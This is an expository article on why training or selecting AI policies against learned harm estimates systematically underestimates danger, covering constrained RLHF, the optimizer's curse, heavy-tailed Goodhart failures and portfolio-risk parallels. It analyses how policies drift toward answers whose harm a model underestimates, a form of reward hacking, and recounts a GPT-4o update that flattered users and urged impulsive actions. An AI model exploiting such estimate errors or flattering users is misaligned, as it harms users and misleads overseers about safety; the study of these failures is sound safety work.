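# Optimizing against learned risk estimates and the systematic underestimation of danger

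## What does it mean to train a policy against a learned estimate of harm?

People who train AI systems can rarely measure harm directly during training. They collect examples, ask people to label them, fit a statistical model to the labels, and adjust the system until the model's estimates of harm are low enough. A bank that picks the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk does something similar. All such estimates contain errors, so a search for low estimates finds both safe options and options whose harm the model underestimates. As a result, the chosen option tends to be more harmful than estimated.

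In *Safe RLHF*, for example, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to make a small language model more helpful without making it more harmful. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime, and as harmful otherwise. They also ranked answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team fitted one model to the helpfulness rankings and another to the safety labels and harmlessness rankings. They then trained the language model to score high on the first while keeping its average score on the second below a limit. All the scores used in this last stage came from the two fitted models.

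A *policy* π is a rule that maps situations to actions. For a chatbot, it maps prompts to answers, and π(y | x) is the probability of giving answer y to prompt x. The *reward* r(x, y) measures how good the answer is, and the *cost* c(x, y) measures how harmful it is. Nobody knows either value for a new answer, so training relies on estimates: r̂ from a reward model and ĉ from a *harm model*, which papers often call a cost model. An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors cancel on average. For an unbiased harm model, if we refit it many times, each time on fresh labels, the average score for a given answer would equal its true harm. This property is defined for an answer fixed in advance, so it guarantees nothing about an answer picked because its score was low.

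### The constrained problem and its multiplier

What the developer would like to solve is this:

> maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's answers to them, and d is the highest average harm the developer will accept. The usual way to solve it is to fold the limit into the objective, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

> L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − λ (E[c(x, y)] − d), with λ ≥ 0

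The multiplier λ acts as a price on harm. Training alternates between two steps, one that changes the policy to raise L at the current price and one that changes the price. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives the standard rule for the second step:

> new λ = max(0, old λ + η (estimated average cost − d))

with η a small step size. In words, λ rises as long as estimated cost exceeds the limit, so that the next change of policy pays more for each unit of harm, and it falls back toward zero once estimated cost drops below the limit. Take d = 0.10, λ = 1 and η = 5. An estimated cost of 0.16 moves λ up to 1.3.

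The rule responds to *estimated* cost, which Dai and colleagues calculate as a moving average of the harm model's scores. If the true average is 0.16 but the harm model estimates 0.07, λ falls from 1 to 0.85, and the penalty weakens even though the policy is over its limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes training more sensitive to errors in cost estimates than in reward estimates. A reward model with inaccurate absolute scores can still improve the policy if it ranks the options correctly, but a harm model's absolute scores must be accurate because the rule compares them with a fixed threshold. Even a small error near that threshold can move λ in the wrong direction.

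When actions have consequences over time, as in robotics, a running total of costs replaces the cost of a single answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this total as the expected sum of future costs, E[Σ γᵗ cₜ], where the discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. A learned estimate of that sum is called a *cost critic*. The constraint and the rule for λ keep the same form.

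A limit on average harm can also let through a few severely harmful answers, even if the harm model is perfect. If 98 out of 100 answers have a harm score of 0 and two have a score of 5, the average is 0.10 and the policy passes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that plan with learned predictions: a planner can meet a limit on expected cost and still allow a small set of severe violations. Dai and colleagues first applied their constraint to every answer, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version.

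Developers also combine the two scores in other ways. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, hold λ fixed and apply the penalty only when estimated average cost is above d. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the language model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights. For GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded answers to safety-related prompts with a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. This reward does not use λ, but it still depends on the estimate of safety. A severe violation with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, but if the scoring model wrongly gives it a 1, it gets its full helpfulness score.

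### Average error, and error where the policy goes

Developers usually judge a harm model by its average error on labelled cases like those it was fitted on. Once they train a policy against the model, the relevant error is the model's error on the answers the policy ends up giving, which can differ greatly from that average.

Suppose a prompt has a hundred possible answers, all equally common in the training data and all with a true harm of 0.3. The harm model scores eighty of them correctly, ten at 0.1 and ten at 0.5, so its average error is zero and its average absolute error is only 0.04. If the limit on average harm is 0.2, no policy can truly meet it, since every answer has a harm of 0.3. But judged by the model's scores, a policy can meet the limit by drawing at least half of its answers from the ten underestimated ones, which made up only a tenth of the training data.

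The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes the same distinction more generally: a reward model can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons while optimization concentrates on the regions where its errors are large. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore does not guarantee a good policy.

The size of the pull can be worked out for a common form of training. Most language-model training adds a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) and weighted by a number τ. Liu and colleagues give the policy that is optimal under such a penalty. With λ held fixed, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes, the constrained problem becomes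 an ordinary one with the modified reward r − λc. Putting the two together gives

> π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( (r̂(x, y) − λ ĉ(x, y)) / τ )

If the harm model underestimates an answer's harm by δ, that answer's weight is exp(λδ/τ) times what it should be. With λ = 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the factor is about 7.4. An overestimate of the same size divides the weight by 7.4. Errors that cancel in the training data therefore stop cancelling in the policy's output. Lowering the penalty coefficient τ or raising the harm multiplier λ makes the imbalance worse. The effect of λ is awkward because the method responds to danger by raising it.

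Real harm models sometimes class unsafe answers as safe. Pandit and colleagues fitted one to 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe and applied it to a Safe RLHF chatbot's answers to 1,000 random prompts. It classed 786 of them as safe, but human experts judged 72 of those, about 9 percent, to be unsafe. For the chatbot trained against this harm model, the figure was 56 of 898, about 6 percent. The second figure may be lower because that chatbot produced fewer unsafe answers to begin with. The published counts leave out the unsafe answers that the harm model caught, so they cannot settle whether training against the model made it more likely to miss an unsafe answer.

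### Where the errors come from

Write H(x, y) for all the harm an answer does, c(x, y) for the part that the labels are meant to capture, and c̄(x, y) for the average score that repeated refits on fresh labels would give. The *underestimation gap*, true harm minus estimated harm, then splits into three parts:

> H − ĉ = (H − c) + (c − c̄) + (c̄ − ĉ)

The gap between actual and estimated harm consists of harm that nobody measures, systematic error (mostly from extrapolation to cases with little data), and random noise. If the harm model is unbiased, the systematic error is zero. The three parts need different remedies, and much of the disagreement over which remedy works is about which part is largest.

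A chatbot that flatters its users can cause harm that the labels in its harm data don't cover. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

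More data of the same kind would not have helped here, because the estimate includes a hazard only after someone decides to measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now lists emotional reliance among the categories tested for users under 18. Wang and colleagues insist on distinguishing hazards that are missing from the estimate from those that are underestimated. Otherwise, people blame the model's inaccuracy for a gap in the objective, or assume its predictions are accurate because the objective is complete.

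**Extrapolation.** A harm model fitted to answers in plain prose has to extrapolate when the policy starts to answer in computer code. This problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was fitted on and the cases it now has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's answers. As Wang and colleagues note, the optimization itself produces the shift here, though in other cases conditions in the world change on their own. A large dataset doesn't necessarily prevent the problem, because it can hold thousands of observations of one scene and almost none of what follows a particular action in it.

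Shortcuts learned from the data can do similar damage. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF harm model reacted to trigger words. For example, it gave an "unsafe" score of 0.80 to an answer that advised a novelist's fictional prisoner to call a locksmith. That error overstates harm and only makes the policy somewhat less helpful. But the same shortcut can let a harmful answer pass if it avoids the trigger words, and a policy trained to lower its harm score will move toward such answers. A shortcut may look harmless on training data in which the words and the harm usually occur together, then fail once the policy has been trained to produce answers in which they don't.

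**Noise** arises when raters disagree about the same answer. In the Safe RLHF data, crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53 percent of the time, so another group of workers would have produced somewhat different labels and a somewhat different harm model. Noise is the easiest of the three to reduce, because collecting more labels per answer shrinks it. Even if the estimate for every answer is right on average, a search for low estimated harm will select answers whose harm is, on average, underestimated.

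Researchers often gauge noise, and to some extent extrapolation, with an *ensemble*, a set of models trained for the same task whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues train several cost networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The predictions of such networks tend to diverge where the data are thin, but their disagreement doesn't reveal harm that the labels omit, because all the networks learn from the same labels.

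A last convention concerns signs. Much of the literature deals with rewards and speaks of *overestimated value*, while the discussion here speaks of *underestimated harm*. They are the same phenomenon. Define value as v = −c, and v̂ − v equals c − ĉ, so a value that is 0.2 too high is a harm that is 0.2 too low. Maximizing estimated value is minimizing estimated harm, and a cautious lower bound on value is a cautious upper bound on harm. (Dai and colleagues also flip the sign of d: they require expected cost plus d to be at most zero.) Wu and colleagues state the basic result on the cost side. If ĉ equals c plus noise that averages zero, then

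> E[min ĉ] ≤ min c

where the minimum runs over the available options. The lowest estimate is on average no higher than the lowest true harm, and usually it is lower. Turned around, the highest estimated value is on average at least as high as the highest true value, which is the form behind what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

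## Why does the option that looks safest tend to be more dangerous than it looks?

Smith and Winkler (2006) named and proved the general result in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each course of action open to a company and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that a company that follows this advice should expect, on average, to get less value than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

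People in several fields had noticed the effect before. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 paper on bidding for oil leases by three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell. The company that wins such an auction tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil, which economists call the winner's curse. In 1974, Brown discussed a similar bias in revenue estimates for capital investments, and in 1984, Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what an option delivers and what the analysis predicted. The example closest to underestimating harm is an auction for a contract, where the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost of the work, as a reader commented under the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

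### The theorem and its proof

Take N options with true harms c(1), …, c(N) and estimates ĉ(1), …, ĉ(N). Each estimate is unbiased: with the true harms held fixed, E[ĉ(i)] = c(i) for every option i. Let s be the option with the lowest estimate, which the developer selects, and let b be the option with the lowest true harm. The theorem says that

> E[c(s) − ĉ(s)] ≥ 0

The left side is the average amount by which the selected option's risk is underestimated. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for values. With the signs reversed, the proof is as follows.

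1. Option b has the lowest true harm, so c(s) ≥ c(b). Subtracting ĉ(s) from both sides gives c(s) − ĉ(s) ≥ c(b) − ĉ(s).
2. Option s has the lowest estimate, so ĉ(s) ≤ ĉ(b). Therefore c(b) − ĉ(s) ≥ c(b) − ĉ(b).
3. Together, c(s) − ĉ(s) ≥ c(b) − ĉ(b). Now take averages over the noise. Since ĉ(b) is unbiased, the right side averages zero, and the left side must average at least zero.

The last step works for b because the true harms alone determine which option b is. It would fail for s because the noise also affects which option s is. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normal, independent or equally large. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the average gap is strictly positive whenever noise has some chance of leading to the wrong choice.

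The gap also splits into two parts:

> c(s) − ĉ(s) = [c(s) − c(b)] + [c(b) − ĉ(s)]

The bracket c(s) − c(b) is *regret*, the extra harm from missing the truly safest option. The bracket c(b) − ĉ(s) is *optimism*, how far the lowest estimate falls below the lowest true harm. The inequality E[min ĉ] ≤ min c covers only optimism, so it understates how wrong the selected option's estimate is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly separates bias in the winner's estimate from regret about the choice in randomized experiments, and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to reduce.

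### How large the gap is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Choosing any of the three causes no regret, but when the estimates are of harm, the lowest is on average 0.85σ below the true harm.

The gap between the lowest estimate and that option's true harm tends to grow with the number of options. The lowest of several independent estimates is above a given value only if all of them are, which becomes less likely with each option added. For equally harmful options, the average gap is 0.56σ with two options, 1.03σ with four and 1.54σ with ten, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. With 30 it is about 2σ, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

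For large N the gap grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N), an approximation that *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also uses. The chance that a normally distributed error is more than x standard deviations too low shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/2), so the lowest of N errors should lie near the point where this chance is 1/N, which is x = √(2 ln N). The formula runs high for realistic N, giving 2.6σ instead of 2.0σ at 30 options and 5.3σ instead of about 4.9σ at a million. Still, it shows that the gap grows slowly, since going from 30 options to a million multiplies it by less than two and a half.

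Equal true harms are in a sense the worst case, since then the estimates differ only by noise. Smith and Winkler therefore also spaced the three true values evenly, a distance Δ apart, with σ = 1. The gaps they published for this case were wrong. In their 2007 *Correction to* the paper, they blamed an error in their simulation and thanked Tim Nieman, a reader at a consulting firm, for spotting it. A selection of the rows:

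| Distance between true values (Δ) | Gap as published in 2006 | Corrected gap | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the true values are one unit apart (Δ = 1), the average gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values is 0.54, not 0.22. The old numbers still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's lecture notes. They happen to match the optimism term almost exactly, which is the average amount by which the best estimate exceeds the best true value, or 0.22 at Δ = 1. The other 0.32 is regret, the average value lost because the wrong option is chosen 27 percent of the time. Greater separation between the true values therefore reduces the gap, but more slowly than the original paper suggested.

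### Choosing among 20 policies

Suppose a developer has trained 20 policies. Their true harm, in harmful answers per 1,000, is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The harm model estimates each policy's harm with independent normal noise, also with standard deviation 1. The developer deploys the policy with the lowest estimate.

Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages 5 − 1.87 × 1.41, or about 2.4. That is 2.6 below the mean, but half of the variance in the estimates is noise, so on average only half of this apparent advantage is real. The selected policy's true harm averages about 3.7. Over a million answers, the developer would expect about 2,400 harmful ones and get about 3,700.

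The choice is still a good one. A policy picked at random would average 5 and the truly safest of the 20 averages 3.1, and choosing by the estimates achieves most of that reduction. No other way of using the 20 estimates would do better. Gelman also stresses that the decision can be sound even though the curse makes the forecast too optimistic.

With 1,000 policies instead of 20, the lowest estimate would average about 0.4 and the selected policy's true harm about 2.7. The wider search finds a safer policy, but the gap between estimated and true harm grows from 1.3 to 2.3. A developer who only needs the safest available policy can ignore this gap, but it matters if anyone uses the estimate itself, for example to decide whether the policy is safe enough to release.

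### Approving whatever passes a limit

A limit on harm produces the same bias without any competition between options. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes it for investments: people overvalue any uncertain prospect that they choose because its estimate exceeds a threshold. The corresponding result for harm takes one line. Fix a policy with true harm c and an unbiased estimate ĉ, and approve it only if ĉ is at most d. Then

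> E[ĉ | ĉ ≤ d] ≤ E[ĉ] = c

because leaving out the high estimates can only lower the average. Among approvals, the estimate is on average too low, even if the developer tests just one policy.

If we approve every policy from the same population whose estimated harm is at most 4, about 24 percent pass. Their estimated harm averages 3.17, but their true harm averages 4.08, which is above the limit. About 55 percent of the approved policies have a true harm of more than 4.

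The severity of this problem depends on how the limit compares with the harm of the policies being screened. If the policies' harm averaged 3 instead of 5, most would pass, with an average estimate of 2.4 and an average true harm of 2.7. The estimates would still be too low, but the approved policies would on average be well within the limit. The problem is worst when the limit is strict and most policies are unsafe, because many of those that pass do so only because their harm was underestimated.

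*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for choices made under a budget. If a planner picks the best strategy among those whose estimated mean cost fits the budget, the chosen strategy's true expected cost can still exceed it. Constrained training of a language model has the same structure, because the multiplier λ responds only to estimated harm. Reinforcement learning over many time steps can repeat this selection at each update, which can compound the underestimates.

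### When the gap is small, and when the choice is wrong

More precise estimates make the underestimate much smaller. If the noise in the 20-policy example had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the lowest estimate would average 2.9 and that policy's true harm would average 3.3, so the gap would be 0.4 instead of 1.3. If the noise comes from independent labelling errors, halving it takes about four times as many labels.

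Errors that all options share do not affect the choice. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with a harm estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by e. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too low, and the actual harm of the option with the lower estimate exceeds its estimate by an average of 0.75e − 0.25e = 0.5e. This average gap is zero if both estimates always err in the same direction. If they always err in opposite directions, one is always too low and the gap is e. For normally distributed errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair of options, the gap under independence is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

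Suppose a harm model underestimates the rate of harmful answers by one per 1,000 for all 20 policies. This doesn't change their ranking, but it makes every policy look safer than it is. Such errors cancel out only across many harm models fitted to fresh labels, and a developer usually relies on one model when deciding which policy to deploy.

Correlation also explains why the gap doesn't become infinite when the options are all the possible settings of a neural network. Nearly identical policies have nearly identical errors, and training visits only a few of the possible policies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that bounds based on the total number of candidates, N, can therefore be far too pessimistic. Earlier work by Russo and Zou instead uses the mutual information I between the estimates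 and the choice, which measures how much the choice depends on the estimates. For normal noise, the gap is at most σ√(2I). Since I cannot exceed ln N, this bound is never worse than σ√(2 ln N), and it is zero if the choice is independent of the estimates.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the option that looks best can be a poor choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One label reads 50 and is accurate to within one coin. The other nine labels can be off by almost 20, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label gets at least four fewer coins than the first box holds. Similarly, a rough evaluation can make a policy look safer than a carefully evaluated one. Shrinking each estimate toward an average, and shrinking noisier estimates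 more, can correct the ranking.

The theorem also assumes unbiased estimates, and systematic errors can make predicted and actual outcomes differ even without noise. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), the true outcome of a treatment is a piecewise linear function of its level, with a peak of height y at level t₀. An overly simple model recommends a level where it predicts an outcome of (1 + t₀)y/2, but the actual outcome is zero. If t₀ is 0.5, the prediction is 0.75y, which looks plausible because it is close to y, the best achievable outcome. A model can fit well overall and still be wrong at the level the optimizer picks.

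### Heavy-tailed errors

In the 20-policy example, a wider search always leads to a safer policy, even though the estimate becomes more misleading. This result depends on the noise being normally distributed. With other kinds of noise, a wider search can stop helping or even undo its earlier gains.

If the estimate ĉ understates the true harm c by X, then ĉ = c − X. A very low estimate can mean that c is low or that X is large. For example, half of all policies might have a true harm of 1 and the other half a true harm of 3. If the harm model gives one of them a score of −9 (many models' scores can go below zero), then X is 10 for a safer policy and 12 for a more harmful one.

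- With standard normal noise, an error of 10 is more than three billion times as likely as an error of 12. The policy is almost certainly one of the safer ones.
- With Laplace noise, whose density falls as e^(−|x|), it is 7.4 times as likely. The ratio stays the same for any lower score.
- With noise from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about twice as likely. At a score of −99 the ratio is down to 1.08, and the score tells the developer almost nothing about harm.

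Student's t is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kx) with k > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered a developer who keeps only options whose learned score, the sum of true value and error, is above some threshold. If the error is independent of true value and its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, raising the threshold raises the average true value without limit, as long as true value has no maximum. But if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average eventually returns to that of an unselected option. They named this outcome after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

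Harm usually has a minimum of zero, so a result for bounded quantities fits it better. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N answers and a reward model picks one. They assumed that the true reward is bounded. The table below restates their results in terms of harm. Its first three rows also assume that errors are independent of true harm.

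| Error in the estimate | True harm of the selected answer as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Falls toward the lowest possible harm |
| Laplace | Falls to a plateau above the lowest possible harm |
| Student's t, Pareto, lognormal | Eventually returns to the average of all answers |
| Normal, but with a spread that depends on true harm | Moves to the level of harm where the spread is largest |

The gap also grows faster when the errors have heavier tails. Zhang and colleagues describe tails with a parameter θ, where the chance of an error above x shrinks roughly as exp(−x^θ). The largest of N such errors grows as (ln N)^(1/θ). Ignoring constants, at N = 1,000 this gives 2.6 for normal errors (θ = 2), 6.9 for θ = 1 and 48 for a heavy tail with θ = 0.5.

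Simulations agree with the theory, but the damage may appear only when the search is large. Kwa and colleagues drew true values with twice the standard deviation of the errors and selected the best-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates. With normal errors, the true value of the selected candidate kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger number. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, a Student's t error with 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, caused no decline up to N = 512 candidates, although theory guarantees one eventually. They also prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N is around 1/δ. A curve that is still rising at the largest N tested therefore doesn't show what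 would happen in larger searches.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the error follows a power law. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a group smaller than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the goal is uniformly distributed and independent of the error, so they are more a warning than a usable safety margin.

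### A distance penalty does not always help

The Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages a policy from moving far from the original model, may not keep it away from extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence, even if the error depends on true value.

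A policy can lower its average estimated harm while staying close to the original model by giving slightly more weight to answers whose harm is extremely underestimated. Suppose the original model underestimates harm by more than 1,000 units in one of every billion answers, and the errors have a power-law tail of exponent 3. If the policy raises that frequency to one in a thousand, its divergence from the original model is only about 0.013, but average estimated harm falls by about 1.5 units. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same reduction would require a divergence of at least 1.1. A policy could therefore meet a limit on *average* estimated harm while 999 of every 1,000 answers stay as harmful as before.

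Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced this failure by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a score with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Late in training, the score passed a billion and the answers consisted largely of that word. A bounded or light-tailed score rules this out, so a harm model that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 is immune to this particular problem. But where true harm is itself heavy-tailed, a bounded score can't distinguish a serious accident from a catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would ignore its largest losses if its developers clipped its rewards.

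Real reward models may not produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores looked roughly normal. An automated search for token sequences with extreme scores found none whose score would outweigh the penalty. This suggests the errors are light-tailed too, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

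### Errors that depend on the harm

Overoptimization still happens in practice, and light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. In their example, the error is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of true value, yet optimization achieves nothing. The score is exact for unusually good and unusually bad options and noisy for ordinary ones, so the highest scores all go to ordinary options with large positive errors.

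Things get worse if the noise is largest for the most harmful options. Suppose a harm model gives safe answers an average score of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and harmful answers an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. In a choice between one safe and one harmful answer, the safe one will usually win. But the lowest scores of harmful answers fall faster as the number of candidates grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a formula for roughly when they catch up, with μ for the average scores and σ for the standard deviations:

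> N* = exp( (μ_harmful − μ_safe)² / (2 (σ_harmful − σ_safe)²) )

Here N* is e⁸, or about 3,000. If the standard deviation for harmful answers were 1.5, N* would be only about 7. When Gui and colleagues simulated noise that was largest for the worst options, best-of-N selection did worse than random choice. In one of the failing cases, the scores still ranked pairs of options correctly 83 percent of the time, so ordinary accuracy tests would have given little warning.

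El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a theoretical case in which optimizing a measure makes the expected true value fall without bound. The measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tails are slightly heavier for worse options. So if harm has no upper limit, even an unbiased harm model with uniform precision may not limit the expected harm of the option that a sufficiently wide search selects.

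Dependence between error and harm does not always change whether optimization helps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers a normal error that may be correlated with a normal goal. As long as the goal varies more than the error, stronger optimization of the measure still improves the goal, though the correlation affects how much. The paper also gives an example with a heavy-tailed error in which, contrary to the usual intuition, the goal deteriorates faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone is not enough to predict the damage.

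Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, providing direct evidence of how often selection backfires. Each model chose among up to 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. For one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest when it chose between two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. For three others, any selection made the results worse, by up to 17 points. The other 59 combinations showed no such problem with up to 32 answers. The test measured correctness rather than harm, and training a policy can search far more widely than picking one answer out of 32.

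## Has this error been found in risk models used in finance?

Researchers have found this error most clearly in investment portfolios, where they can calculate how large it should be and check the answer against share prices. Models of mortgage default and banks' internal credit models have also underestimated risk, sometimes severely, but random noise explains at most part of those underestimates.

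### Portfolios chosen for low risk

In the method that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor divides money among p assets by choosing weights w, which sum to 1, that minimize the variance of the portfolio's return for a given expected return. The variance is w′Σw, where Σ is the *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each asset's return varies and how closely each pair of assets moves together. Nobody knows Σ, so the investor computes an estimate, Σ̂, from n past observations, such as daily returns, and minimizes w′Σ̂w instead.

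The usual estimate Σ̂ is unbiased, so for weights fixed in advance the estimated variance is right on average. For the weights that minimize it, El Karoui (2010), in *High-Dimensionality Effects in the Markowitz Problem and Other Quadratic Programs*, showed that

> lowest estimated variance ≈ (1 − p/n) × lowest true variance

if returns are normally distributed and independent over time. With 100 assets and a year of daily returns (n ≈ 250), the factor is 0.6. The estimate is 40 percent below the variance of the best portfolio that the investor could possibly have chosen.

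The factor comes from counting degrees of freedom, as in regression. A sample of n returns contains n − 1 independent deviations from the average. If the weights must satisfy k constraints, the investor can adjust p − k of them freely, and fitting these to the sample cancels p − k of the deviations. The estimated variance therefore equals the true minimum times a chi-squared variable with n − 1 − (p − k) degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1. If the only constraint is that the weights sum to 1, this multiplier averages 0.60 in the example, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so almost every investor in this position would underestimate the risk.

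Suppose the 100 assets are independent and each has a variance of 1. Any combination of them whose squared weights sum to 1 also has a variance of 1. But in a sample of 250 days, the estimated variances of these combinations range from about (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))², or from 0.14 to 2.7, where p is the number of assets and n is the number of days. An investor who minimizes the estimated variance puts extra weight on combinations near the bottom of this range, which are no safer than the others. El Karoui finds that if the investor also estimates expected returns from the same data, the risk looks even lower and the expected return looks too high.

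El Karoui's factor compares the estimated risk with the risk of the best possible portfolio, but the investor ends up with a different portfolio. *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II* (Pafka and Kondor, 2002) calculates that portfolio's true risk, measured by standard deviation. If the best possible portfolio has a risk of 1, the chosen portfolio has an estimated risk of √(1 − p/n) and a true risk of 1/√(1 − p/n). For p = 100 assets and n = 250 days, these are 0.77 and 1.29. If the best portfolio's returns have a standard deviation of 10 percent a year, the investor expects a standard deviation of 7.7 percent and gets 12.9 percent. Of this 5.2-point gap, 2.3 points are optimism, because the estimate is lower than the best achievable risk, and 2.9 are regret, because the investor missed the best portfolio.

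Their simulations closely match the formulas:

| Assets | Observations | Estimated risk | True risk | Later risk ÷ estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 500 | 750 | 0.57 | 1.73 | 3.00 |

The last column uses the risk an investor would observe by holding the portfolio for another period of the same length. Pafka and Kondor's earlier paper, *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization*, was more reassuring, finding that the chosen portfolio's true risk was typically no more than 5 to 15 percent above the minimum. According to the later formula, keeping the excess risk that low requires about four to eleven observations per asset. The investor with 100 assets and 250 days has only two and a half.

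Pafka and Kondor also tested real share prices. They took daily returns on 400 large US stocks from 1991 to 1996 and formed four groups of 100. For each group, they chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk over 600 days and measured its risk over the next 600. The later risk averaged 1.36 times the estimate, compared with 1.19 in the simulations. Swapping the two periods gave 1.44, so a steady rise in volatility could not explain the higher ratio. When they assigned alternate days to the two samples, so that both covered the same years, the ratio was 1.22. Selection on noise explains a ratio of about 1.2, and the rest probably comes from changes in volatility between the periods.

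For comparison, they simulated an investor who spreads money equally over 100 assets and has only 100 observations. The ratio of estimated to true risk averaged 1.00. For an optimized portfolio with as many assets as observations, the formula gives an estimated risk of zero. A noisy matrix can therefore be useless for choosing a portfolio even if it can measure the risk of one that someone chose on other grounds.

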